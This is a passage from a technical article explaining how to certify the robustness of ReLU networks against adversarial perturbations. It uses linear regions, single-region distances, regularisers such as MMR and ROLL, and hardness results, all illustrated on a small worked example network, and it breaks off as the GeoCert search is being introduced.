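# Certifying neural network robustness from linear regions: exact and approximate partitions

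## Robustness certificates and the linear regions of a ReLU network

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input, up to a stated size, alters the class that a neural network assigns to it. Interest in such proofs followed the finding that a barely visible change to an image can flip a classifier's prediction, sometimes with high confidence in the wrong class. Newer attacks have broken most defences designed against known attacks. A certificate covers every change up to the stated size, including changes that no attacker has tried.

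For one large family of networks the proof can rest on plain geometry. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. A network whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs divides the space of its inputs into convex pieces, the linear regions, and on each piece it is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. This division is the partition. (It is a partition of the input space and has no connection with the defences against data poisoning that split the training data into parts.)

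### What a certificate asserts

Formal verification needs a property that can be stated mathematically. Bollig (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that defining mathematically when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. Robustness is easier to state, because "every input near this one receives the same class" is precise once "near" is defined.

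In robustness certification, "near an input" usually means inside an l_p ball around it. The l_p ball of radius r around an input u contains every input u + δ for which the l_p norm of the change δ is at most r. For p = 2 the norm is the ordinary length of δ, for p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, and for p = ∞ it is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. The same radius can allow very different changes under different norms. On images with pixel values between 0 and 1, an l_∞ ball of radius 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of the full range at the same time, while an l_1 ball of radius 0.1 limits the total change across all pixels to 0.1.

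An adversarial example is an input that is close to a correctly classified one but receives a different class. The pointwise robustness at an input u is the distance from u to the nearest input of another class. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) defines it as the smallest distance from u to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) writes the same quantity as an optimisation problem, which minimises the norm of δ subject to some other class scoring at least as high as the original class at u + δ. The problem can also require u + δ to be a legitimate input, for instance an image whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1.

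Computing pointwise robustness exactly takes a lot of computation, so most methods find an upper or lower bound instead. An attack searches for an adversarial example. If it finds one at distance 0.3, the pointwise robustness is at most 0.3. If it finds none, it gives no bound, since a better search might have succeeded. A certificate gives a certified radius, which is a proven lower bound. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, stress that a security guarantee needs the lower bound, although researchers had often reported the distortions found by attacks as if they measured robustness. Neither bound measures whether a prediction is correct, so a network can be provably robust on a traffic sign that it misclassifies.

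### From an activation pattern to an affine map

Let W₁, W₂ and so on be the weight matrices of the layers, and b₁, b₂ and so on their bias vectors. The first layer computes z₁ = W₁x + b₁, and each later layer computes

zₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ ReLU(zₖ) + bₖ₊₁.

The entries of zₖ are the pre-activations, the inputs to the ReLUs of layer k. The last layer has no ReLU and outputs the class scores.

Now run the network once on u and note for each ReLU whether its pre-activation is positive (the ReLU is on) or negative (it is off). This list of states is the activation pattern of u. Write the states of layer k along the diagonal of a matrix Dₖ, with 1 for on and 0 for off. For any input that shares the pattern of u, applying the ReLUs of layer k gives the same result as multiplying by Dₖ. The nonlinearity is gone, and the first two layers multiply out to

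z₂ = W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₂D₁b₁ + b₂).

The same step works at every depth. If zₖ = Vₖx + cₖ, then Vₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖVₖ and cₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Dₖcₖ + bₖ₊₁, starting from V₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁. The final V and c define the network's affine map on the region. Croce and colleagues note that one forward pass yields all of these matrices with little extra computation.

The intermediate matrices also describe the region itself. ReLU number i of layer k keeps its state as long as

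(row i of Vₖ)·x + (entry i of cₖ) ≥ 0 if it is on at u, or ≤ 0 if it is off.

That makes one linear inequality per hidden ReLU. Each inequality holds on one side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the region is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is convex. The inequality for a ReLU in the third layer uses V₃, which is correct only where the first two layers keep their activation pattern. Singla and Feizi therefore prove the result by induction. They take the region of the network without its last hidden layer and intersect it with the half-spaces that this layer adds.

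Many of the inequalities may be redundant, because the others already imply them. The rest define the region's facets, the flat sides whose dimension is one less than that of the input space. On a facet, some pre-activation equals zero, so that ReLU can count as either on or off, and the affine maps on the two sides agree there. Inside the region, the decision boundary between the predicted class and a rival class is also flat, because both scores are affine and any ties between them lie along a hyperplane. Jordan and colleagues state that their geometric results extend to networks with convolutional, skip and pooling layers.

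### Network A

A network with two inputs and three ReLUs is small enough to check by hand, and it will serve as the test case for every method that follows. Its output is a margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of its only rival:

g(x) = 4 − 0.5 ReLU(x₁ + 4) − 2.5 ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂ − 2).

The input to certify is u = (0, 0), and the class stays the same as long as g is positive. The three pre-activations at u are 4, −1 and −2, so the pattern is on, off, off. With only the first ReLU contributing, g reduces to 4 − 0.5(x₁ + 4) = 2 − 0.5x₁, which gives a margin of 2 at u. The region is defined by x₁ ≥ −4, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 2.

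Three ReLUs could have eight on/off patterns, but two of these never occur, which leaves six regions. The two are ruled out because the second ReLU is on only where x₁ exceeds 1, and the first is always on there too.

| Region | Where | Pattern | g on the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| centre | −4 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 2 | on, off, off | 2 − 0.5x₁ |
| right | x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≤ 2 | on, on, off | 4.5 − 3x₁ |
| top | −4 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 2 | on, off, on | 4 − 0.5x₁ − x₂ |
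| top right | x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ 2 | on, on, on | 6.5 − 3x₁ − x₂ |
| left | x₁ ≤ −4, x₂ ≤ 2 | off, off, off | 4 |
| top left | x₁ ≤ −4, x₂ ≥ 2 | off, off, on | 6 − x₂ |

The table shows that when x₂ is at most 2, g is zero only at x₁ = 1.5, in the right region. All other points on the decision boundary have x₂ above 2 and are farther from (0, 0). The pointwise robustness at (0, 0) is therefore 1.5. This value is the same in every l_p norm because the nearest point where g = 0, (1.5, 0), differs from (0, 0) in only one coordinate. An attack that tried (2, 0) would find g = −1.5 and establish an upper bound of 2. A proof that the predicted class doesn't change within distance 1 would give a correct but conservative lower bound of 1.

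The table also shows why an affine map must not be used outside its region. The formula for the centre, 2 − 0.5x₁, stays positive until x₁ = 4, so applying it past x₁ = 1 would certify a radius more than twice the true distance.

### Why deeper boundaries bend

Network A has one hidden layer, and its region boundaries are complete straight lines. In deeper networks, only the first layer's boundaries are unbent. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes how boundaries from later layers fold. A ReLU in the second layer has a flat boundary in the space of first-layer outputs, but in the input space that boundary folds each time it crosses a first-layer hyperplane. Third-layer boundaries fold where they meet those of the first two layers, and later layers follow the same pattern.

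The boundary of a second-layer ReLU is the set where one row of V₂x + c₂ equals zero. Here V₂ = W₂D₁W₁, and D₁ contains the on/off states of the first layer. When x crosses a first-layer boundary, an entry of D₁ switches, so the coefficients change and the second-layer boundary bends. The pieces stay joined because the pre-activation is continuous.

For example, feeding the margin g of network A into one more ReLU creates a unit whose boundary is the set g = 0, which is also the decision boundary of network A. This boundary runs straight up along x₁ = 1.5 to (1.5, 2), where it meets the line x₂ = 2 and bends. It then runs to (1, 3.5), bends at the line x₁ = 1, continues to (−4, 6), bends again and follows x₂ = 6 to the left indefinitely. The same holds in large networks. Balestriero and colleagues picture a classifier of two cat breeds whose decision boundary is one last-layer hyperplane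 that the four earlier layers have folded many times.

Jordan and colleagues prove that the linear regions form a polyhedral complex, which means that any two regions that touch share a complete face of both. The bricks of an ordinary wall fail this condition, since the end of one brick sits halfway along the side of another. They prove this by adding the ReLUs one at a time. Cutting a region with a hyperplane produces two pieces that share the cut as a full face. When a later ReLU cuts two neighbouring regions along different hyperplanes, its pre-activation still takes the same values on their shared face, so both cuts meet that face in the same place and the resulting pieces still share complete faces.

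Each facet thus separates exactly two regions. Crossing a facet flips exactly one ReLU, except for special choices of weights, such as those that give two ReLUs the same boundary. In network A, crossing x₁ = 1 from the centre turns on the second ReLU and leaves the others unchanged. Any method that moves from region to region relies on this.

### Soundness, completeness and the cost of an exact answer

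A verification method is sound if it never reports that a non-robust input is robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides correctly whether an input is robust. For network A, a method that can prove a radius of 1 and returns "unknown" for any larger radius is sound but incomplete. A method that extended the centre formula and reported a radius of 4 would be unsound, so its output would not be a certificate.

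In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built an early sound and complete solver and tested it on networks of 300 ReLUs from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Given a radius, the solver either finds an adversarial example in the l_∞ ball or proves that there is none. Repeating the query with different radii narrows the bounds on the pointwise robustness, which was between 0.025 and 0.05 for one test input. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1. A larger ball generally intersects more linear regions, so the solver has more cases to check.

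The same paper contains the basic hardness result, that deciding whether some input within given linear constraints produces an output within given linear constraints is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think impossible. The argument encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Every variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A clause with entries q₁, q₂, q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which equals 1 if at least one entry is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The clause values sum to the number of clauses exactly when all the clauses hold, and extra ReLUs are meant to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

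Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two flaws in the published proof. It did not bound the number of digits the sought input might need, and its method for keeping inputs near 0 and 1 did not work as claimed. They repaired both, so the theorem stands, and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. These networks have the same shape as network A, but with more inputs and ReLUs.

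The difficulty apparently does not depend on awkward input sets or rare alignments of the weights. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verifying a property for all inputs in a set is hard for every choice of set that contains an open set, again with one hidden layer and one output. Fixing a small, simple set in advance therefore does not help in the worst case. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, let an adversary choose the network and then added random noise with standard deviation 1/2048 to every weight and bias. No sound and complete verifier can have polynomial expected running time on every such network, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve all of NP. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are typically hard to verify,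 and the solver results above suggest that solvers can readily answer many practical questions.

The exact problem is hard because of the choice of region. In Sälzer and Lange's repaired proof, one guesses the state of every ReLU. Once this pattern is fixed, the remaining question is a linear programme, an optimisation under linear inequalities that computers solve in polynomial time. N ReLUs have up to 2ᴺ patterns, though far fewer may occur. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that, for several closely related problems, no algorithm can do much better than enumeration in the worst case. The region that contains the input needs no search, because one forward pass gives its pattern.

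## Certifying from the one region that contains the input

The linear region containing an input u and the network's affine map on that region are enough for a first certificate. If a ball around u stays inside the region and contains no point where a rival class ties with the predicted class, it contains no adversarial example.

### Two distances

Croce and colleagues reduce the check to two distances. The first, d_B, is the distance from u to the boundary of its linear region. The second, d_D, is the distance from u to the nearest decision hyperplane, on which the region's affine map gives the predicted class and one rival equal scores. Because d_D is computed without regard to the region's boundary, the nearest decision hyperplane may lie outside the region, where the network applies a different affine map.

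Both numbers come from the same expression. In the l_p norm, the distance from u to the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 is

|w·u + b| / ‖w‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual of the l_p norm. The l_2 norm is its own dual, and l_1 and l_∞ are duals of each other. To derive the expression, let δ be a change that moves u onto the hyperplane, so that w·δ = −(w·u + b). Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, then gives ‖δ‖_p ≥ |w·u + b| / ‖w‖_q, and some such δ achieves equality.

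The distance d_B is the smallest value of the expression over all hidden ReLUs, with w equal to row i of Vₖ and b equal to entry i of cₖ. The distance d_D is the smallest value over all rival classes, with w equal to the difference between the predicted class's row of the final V and the rival's row. If w is zero, the quantity is constant within the region, so the distance counts as infinite.

The distance d_B from u to the region's boundary equals r, the smallest distance from u to any of the ReLU hyperplanes. Every point less than r away from u lies on the same side of every hyperplane as u, so the region contains the ball of radius r around u. The nearest point on the nearest hyperplane is on the surface of that ball, so it is also on the region's boundary. Redundant inequalities therefore don't change the minimum, and computing d_B doesn't require finding out which inequalities define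 facets.

The smaller of d_B and d_D is a certified radius. If a point v is within this radius of u, its distance from u is less than d_B, so it lies in the same region as u and the affine map gives its true scores. Its distance from u is also less than d_D, so it lies on the same side of every decision hyperplane as u and the class predicted for u still scores highest.

When d_D is at most d_B, d_D equals the pointwise robustness. The nearest point on the nearest decision hyperplane then lies in the region or on its boundary, where the affine map is still correct, so the network does have a tie there. No tie can be closer, by the argument just given. When d_B is smaller, the proof only rules out ties closer than d_B, so the true distance could be d_B or any larger value.

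### The calculation on network A

The three ReLU hyperplanes of network A, x₁ = −4, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, are at distances 4, 1 and 2 from (0, 0), so d_B = 1. The margin in the centre region is 2 − 0.5x₁, so d_D = 2/0.5 = 4. The certificate is the smaller of the two, 1, while the true radius is 1.5. Reporting d_D alone would be unsound, because it would again extend the centre formula beyond its region.

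Other inputs to the same network give different results. All distances in the table are in the l_2 norm.

| Input | Region | d_B | d_D | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | centre | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (1.3, 0) | right | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0, 3) | top | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (−6, 0) | left | 2 | infinite | 2 | 6 |

At (−6, 0) the margin is constant, so the region contains no decision boundary, yet the certified radius is only a third of the distance to the nearest tie. At (0, 3) the distance to the decision hyperplane depends on the norm. The margin there is 1 and w is (−0.5, −1), whose l_1, l_2 and l_∞ norms are 1.5, about 1.12 and 1. Dividing the margin by these norms gives distances of about 0.67 in the l_∞ norm, about 0.89 in l_2 and 1 in l_1. All three certificates are exact because none of these distances exceeds d_B, which is 1 in every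 norm.

For images, pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The nearest point on a hyperplane may fall outside that range, and the nearest valid image on the hyperplane is then farther away. Finding this constrained distance requires solving a convex problem in one variable, because it has no closed form. Croce and colleagues sort the hyperplanes by unconstrained distance and solve the constrained problem in that order. They stop when the smallest constrained distance so far is below the next unconstrained one, usually after checking a small fraction of the hyperplanes. Including the constraint raised their lower bounds by 20% on average and sometimes turned a lower bound into an exact answer.

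### The simplex certificate and a certificate over all patterns

Singla and Feizi arrived at the same certificate in the l_2 norm, apparently independently, and named it the simplex certificate. They emphasise its speed. For a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the calculation took 0.0037 seconds, while three competing lower-bound methods took between 0.7 and 1.3 seconds. They copied the competitors' times from the original publications, so differences in hardware and code may account for some of the gap. They compared these methods only on running time, not on the size of the certified radii, so it is unclear how much smaller the radii from the faster method are, if at all.

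Their other certificate, for networks with one hidden layer, doesn't use the region's boundary. Each of the 2ᴺ activation patterns defines an affine map, and one can compute the distance from u to that map's decision hyperplane. The smallest of these distances can't exceed the pointwise robustness, because the closest adversarial example lies in a region with one of these patterns.

The list includes patterns that no input produces. The proof still holds, because extra candidates can only lower the minimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule for such methods, which is that a relaxation (a simpler set that contains every true behaviour of the network) may include activations that never occur but must not exclude any that do.

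For network A, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ denote the three on/off states, each 0 or 1. A pattern's affine map equals 4 − 2θ₁ + 2.5θ₂ + 2θ₃ at (0, 0), and its coefficient vector has length √((0.5θ₁ + 2.5θ₂)² + θ₃²). Dividing the value by the length gives 1.5 for the pattern on, on, off, about 2.06 for all three on, and 2.6 for off, on, off, which is one of the two impossible patterns. The minimum over all eight is 1.5, the exact answer. This match is partly luck, because all three output weights of network A are negative, which makes g the smallest of its eight affine formulas everywhere. With output weights of both signs, a formula can reach zero outside its own region, closer to u than any real tie.

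Listing every pattern is practical for eight patterns but not for the 2¹⁰²⁴ patterns of a network with 1,024 hidden units, so Singla and Feizi relax the problem in two ways. First, they let each θ take any value between 0 and 1. Second, they replace the length of the coefficient vector, which depends on the pattern, with an upper bound that is the same for every pattern. This bound is the length of the output weight vector times the largest factor by which W₁ can stretch a vector. The relaxed problem is convex. On network A, the smallest numerator is 2 and the bound on the length is √7.5 × √2 ≈ 3.87, so the certificate drops to about 0.52, roughly half of what the single region gives.

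In their experiment, too, the simplex certificate was clearly larger than the all-pattern certificate for every example they plotted, using a network with 1,024 hidden units that separated high digits from low ones. The all-pattern approach is also hard to extend to deeper networks, where the numerator becomes a polynomial in the on/off states.

### Why ordinary training leaves almost nothing to certify

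The weakness of the single-region method is that d_B is a minimum over every hidden ReLU in the network, so one hyperplane close to the input limits the certificate even if all the others are far away. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions but does not reward keeping these hyperplanes away from the data.

The regions are tiny. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, measured d_B in the l_2 norm for a four-layer MNIST network with 98% accuracy. The median over the test images was 0.0006 and the largest value was 0.0091. No two of the 10,000 test images shared a region. Croce and colleagues showed that the average distance to the decision boundary of an ordinarily trained MNIST network with ten hidden layers lies between 0.13 and 0.70. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that the certificate from one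 region typically covers less than a hundredth of the true distance.

One can address this limitation either by continuing the proof into neighbouring regions or by training the network so that the region containing the input is large.

### The maximum margin regulariser

Croce and colleagues took the training route. They add a penalty to the usual training loss, the maximum margin regulariser or MMR. For a training point x it is

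MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − s_D(x)/γ_D).

The first term penalises a region boundary that is closer to x than γ_B, a target distance that the user sets. The penalty is 1 when x lies on the boundary and falls linearly to 0 as the distance increases to γ_B.

The second term does the same for the decision hyperplanes, with its own target γ_D. It uses a signed distance s_D, which compares the true class of x, rather than the predicted class, with the other classes. With an unsigned distance, training would push the boundary farther from a misclassified point and make the misclassification more robust. The signed distance is negative at such a point, so the term exceeds 1 and training pulls the boundary back across the point.

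For network A at (0, 0) with both targets equal to 2, the second term of the penalty is zero because s_D = 4. The first term is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, so the whole penalty comes from the hyperplane x₁ = 1. If training then changes the bias of the second ReLU from −1 to −2, this hyperplane moves to x₁ = 2, which makes d_B = 2 and the penalty zero. The certificate doubles from 1 to 2, and the true l_2 radius grows from 1.5 to 7/3 because the steep part of the margin begins farther from the input.

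In practice, the nearest hyperplane alone gives too weak a signal, because each update would move only one hyperplane. The experiments therefore average the first term over the nearest k_B region hyperplanes and the second over the nearest k_D decision hyperplanes. During training, k_B falls from 10% to 2% of all hidden units, so the first term gradually narrows to the closest hyperplanes. The best results came from equal targets γ_B and γ_D, usually 1.5 to 2 times the radius to be certified. Setting γ_D below γ_B favours exact answers, because it makes d_D ≤ d_B more common.

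### What MMR achieved

The experiments used MNIST, German traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with fully connected networks of 1,024 hidden units and small convolutional networks. The next table shows the share of test images for which d_D was at most d_B in the l_2 norm. For these images, one region was enough to compute the exact pointwise robustness.

| Data | Network | Ordinary training | With MMR |
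|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | one hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs | ten hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% |
| Traffic signs | convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | one hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ten hidden layers | 0.04% | 9.90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| MNIST | one hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| MNIST | ten hidden layers | 0.02% | 0.06% |
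| MNIST | convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The figure of 99.97% may be an error. Elsewhere, Croce and colleagues report exact answers for 12,596 of 12,630 test images, or 99.73%, for what appears to be the same network. By either figure, nearly every traffic sign image got an exact answer from a calculation that used only the region containing it. The network's test error also fell slightly, from 12.27% to 11.15%.

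This success is less valuable because it did not extend to the convolutional network, which classified traffic signs better, with a test error of 7.40% under MMR. Checking one region never determined whether that network was robust, possibly in part because it has several thousand ReLUs, while the fully connected networks have 1,024.

The certificate from one region is also not especially strong when it isn't exact. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer trained with MMR, the average certified l_2 radius was 0.22, while a relaxation method by Wong and Kolter, which bounds many regions together, certified 0.69 on the same network. On Fashion-MNIST the two averages were 0.30 and 0.50. They were equal only on traffic signs, at 0.69. For this reason, Croce and colleagues used Wong and Kolter's method instead of their own in their main evaluation of MMR. They present d_B and d_D chiefly as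 quantities that training can increase directly.

An ablation tested whether the region term is needed. Networks trained with only the decision term resisted attacks about as well as those trained with both terms, but much less of their robustness could be proven. On Fashion-MNIST with ten hidden layers, the average distance at which an attack succeeded was 1.18 with both terms and 1.15 with the decision term alone. The average proven lower bound, again by Wong and Kolter's method, fell from 0.68 to 0.13. For the traffic-sign network with ten hidden layers, the bound fell by a similar proportion, from 0.64 to 0.12. Moving the current region's decision hyperplane farther from the input does little to help a proof when the region's boundary is much closer than that hyperplane.

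Large regions also help verifiers that don't use d_B. Mixed-integer programming gives exact answers by using a 0-or-1 variable for the state of each unstable ReLU, meaning one whose state is not the same for all inputs in the ball. ReLUs switch only at region boundaries, so moving the boundaries away from the data leaves fewer unstable ReLUs. Croce and colleagues gave a solver 120 seconds for each of 1,000 MNIST images, with an l_∞ radius of 0.1. On an ordinarily trained convolutional network, it ran for almost 2,000 minutes and certified at most 1% of the images. On MMR-trained networks, it finished in 35 to 79 minutes and settled between 99.3% and 100% of them. The time limit allowed 2,000 minutes in total, so the solver must have reached it on nearly every image for the ordinary network. The reported 51-fold speed-up is therefore probably an underestimate.

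Robustness of this kind comes with lower accuracy on harder data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, combining MMR with adversarial training (training on examples that an attack has altered) raised test error from 24.6% to 35.4%. But the upper bound on the share of images that an l_∞ change of 2/255 could make the network misclassify fell from 100% to 54.2%, compared with 88.5% for adversarial training alone.

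### Exact answers as a test of attacks

Inputs with known pointwise robustness can also be used to measure how far an attack overshoots the smallest change that succeeds. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to look for that change, was then among the strongest available. Croce and colleagues ran it on the 12,596 traffic signs whose exact robustness they knew. The attack's change was at least 10% longer than the shortest one for 2,330 signs (18.5%), at least 20% longer for 1,145, and 235% longer in the worst case.

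On most images the attack's distance was close to the exact robustness, so averages over a test set would look reasonable. For an individual input, though, it could overstate the robustness more than threefold. The attack was also slower, taking 16,327 seconds, while the exact answers and lower bounds together took 1,701. This advantage over the attack depends on the network, since exact answers are this common only where training has enlarged the regions.

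### Training for stable ReLUs

A few weeks before MMR appeared as a preprint, another group had attacked the same bottleneck from the side of the solver. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, fix the l_∞ ball that they intend to verify and penalise each ReLU that is unstable on it. Given a lower bound l and an upper bound u on a ReLU's pre-activation over the ball, the penalty is

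−tanh(1 + u·l).

If both bounds have the same sign, the ReLU is stable, u·l is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If they have opposite signs, u·l is negative and the penalty rises towards +1. The penalty is smooth, so gradient descent can minimise it, unlike a plain count of unstable ReLUs.

For network A and an l_∞ ball of radius 1.5 around (0, 0), the pre-activations range over [2.5, 5.5], [−2.5, 0.5] and [−3.5, −0.5]. Only the second ReLU is unstable, so a solver must check two cases instead of eight. The unstable ReLU has a penalty of about 0.24, and the other two have penalties within 0.01 of −1.

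The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. These ranges are often too wide in deeper layers, so the method treats some stable ReLUs as unstable, but it never treats an unstable ReLU as stable. Xiao and colleagues use this penalty only for training. The solver that does the proof computes its own bounds afterwards, so a poor choice of penalty can slow the proof down but can't make it unsound.

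Much of their improvement came before they added the stability penalty. With adversarial training alone, their solver proved robustness at radius 0.1 for 19% of a sample of 100 MNIST images, with an hour allowed for each. Adding methods that set many weights to zero raised this to 89% of the full test set, with two minutes allowed per image. Removing ReLUs that rarely changed state raised it to 91.6%, and adding the stability penalty raised it to 94.3%. The penalty mainly improved speed, cutting the average solving time by a factor of 4 to 13 on MNIST and 1.6 to 3.7 on CIFAR-10. A heavier penalty cut the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% and made solving 65 times faster, but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point.

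On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the share of images with a proof rose from 7.1% to 20.3%, while test accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5% and accuracy under a strong attack fell from 31.3% to 26.8%. The network that was easier to verify was thus probably less robust, but the solver could prove more of its robustness because it finished within the time limit more often. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than their penalty leaves.

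Croce and colleagues compared MMR with the stability penalty. On MNIST, with MMR combined with adversarial training, a change within radius 0.1 could cause misclassification on at most 3.6% of images, against 5.7% with the stability penalty. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, both bounds were about 54%, and MMR had the lower test error. However, the MMR figures cover only the first 1,000 test images, while those for the stability penalty come from the earlier publication and cover the full test sets.

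### Larger regions for stable derivatives

At about the same time, Lee and colleagues enlarged linear regions to make explanations of a network's predictions more stable. Users often explain a prediction by its derivatives with respect to the input, which indicate how strongly each pixel affects a score. Such an explanation is of little use if the derivatives change abruptly between almost identical images. The derivatives are constant within a linear region, so the explanation provably stays the same throughout any ball around the input that lies inside the region.

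In the l_2 norm, this radius is exactly d_B. Lee and colleagues write it as the minimum of |z|/‖∇z‖₂ over all hidden pre-activations z, where ∇z is the gradient with respect to the input. A decision boundary may still cut through the region, so a robustness certificate also needs the second distance, d_D. A large region doesn't guarantee a sensible classification either. In one of their networks, similar-looking images of 1s and 7s fell in the same region.

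Maximising the ratio directly turned out to be difficult. A small gradient in the denominator can send it towards infinity, and only the nearest hyperplane matters. Lee and colleagues use the fact that one can multiply the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant without changing the network's output. This freedom allows them to ask for |z| ≥ 1 at every training point and then make the gradients small. Their loss, named ROLL for "robust local linearity", adds up

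‖∇z‖₂² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|)

over the hidden ReLUs, where C sets the weight of the requirement on |z|. With accuracy unchanged at 98%, the median d_B on MNIST rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092. Giving up one percentage point of accuracy raised it to 0.0297, and the 10,000 test images then occupied 8,523 distinct linear regions.

These MNIST values are proven, because the method computes every gradient exactly. It fixes the activation pattern, then sends a zero vector and one test vector per input coordinate through the resulting linear network. The paper also certifies l_1 balls, which have 2D corners in D dimensions, by checking that every corner satisfies the region's inequalities. Checking corners is infeasible for an l_∞ ball, which has 2ᴰ of them, but the dual-norm expression for d_B covers that case without checking corners.

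Photographs of 299 by 299 pixels have about 270,000 input coordinates, too many for even one test vector each. For training, Lee and colleagues therefore sampled a few hundred coordinates at random and scaled up the result, which gives an unbiased estimate of the summed squared gradients. Using this estimate in the training loss doesn't invalidate any later proof, because it affects only which network training produces.

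Estimating the gradient's squared length by random sampling could make a certificate wrong, even if the estimate is right on average. At the input (0, 3) of network A, the margin's gradient is (−0.5, −1), so its squared length is 1.25. Sampling one of the two coordinates and doubling its square gives either 0.5 or 2, which average to 1.25. But an estimate of 0.5 would put the decision hyperplane at a distance of 1.41 instead of the true 0.89, so the certified radius could be too large.

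For the large photographs, Lee and colleagues computed no certified radii and instead tested the stability of derivatives by experiment. They drew 8,000 random points from an l_∞ ball of radius 8/256 around each image to estimate the average change in the derivatives, and used a genetic algorithm to look for the largest change. With ROLL, the median of the largest change found fell modestly, from 1,118 to 1,047. Such a search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. The proof that ROLL enlarges regions therefore concerns small networks, and for the 18-layer network on photographs there is only sampled evidence of steadier derivatives.

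### A limit on flat certificates

In the years after the 2018 and 2019 experiments with MMR, stable ReLUs and ROLL, some of the strongest certified training moved to a cruder measure, the Lipschitz constant. This constant K is an upper limit on how fast the network's margin can change per unit of distance anywhere, so an input is certified at radius ε if its margin exceeds εK. In network A the margin changes fastest in the top right region, where the gradient (−3, −1) has length √10. With a margin of 2 at (0, 0), the certified l_2 radius is 2/√10 ≈ 0.63. This is less than the radius of 1 that the region gives, but the proof remains valid across ReLU hyperplanes because K holds in every region. The regions can therefore be small, as long as the margin never changes too fast.

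Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, reports that methods with deterministic l_2 guarantees had stalled at correctly classifying and certifying about 60% of CIFAR-10 images. He attributes part of the difficulty to piecewise linearity. Where a decision boundary has a corner, the points at distance ε from it on the outer side of the corner form a curved surface. The set of inputs that a Lipschitz certificate can certify at radius ε for a piecewise linear network has a flat-sided boundary, so it must leave out some robust inputs. The certificate from a single region has the same limitation, because d_B and d_D are distances to hyperplanes and the inputs with a certified radius of exactly ε therefore form flat pieces.

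The loss can be severe in high dimensions. Leino considers a corner where d perpendicular half-spaces meet, and the cube of side ε opposite it. A Lipschitz certificate fails everywhere in this cube, but only the points within ε of the corner are actually not robust. By his formula, those points fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions and about 0.25% in ten, so nearly all the failures in ten dimensions are unnecessary.

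Extra capacity can reduce the loss, since many small linear pieces can approximate a curve, but this conflicts with training for a few large regions. Leino also proves that Lipschitz certification can be exact for any decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce, if the trained function can have curved level sets. He therefore suggests moving to smooth activation functions, which would produce networks without linear regions.

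## Extending the certificate across neighbouring regions

The single-region certificate for network A at (0, 0) stops at radius 1 because the line x₁ = 1 is the edge of the only region it uses. The predicted class changes only at x₁ = 1.5, in the next region, so a proof that also used that region's affine map could certify a radius of up to 1.5. Jordan and colleagues' GeoCert algorithm uses this idea. It starts from the region that contains the input and adds neighbouring regions in order of distance until it meets the decision boundary. This gives the exact pointwise robustness in any l_p norm with p at least 1.

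### The search

GeoCert keeps its facets in a priority queue, from which the algorithm always removes the facet closest to the input u. Removing a facet is called popping it.

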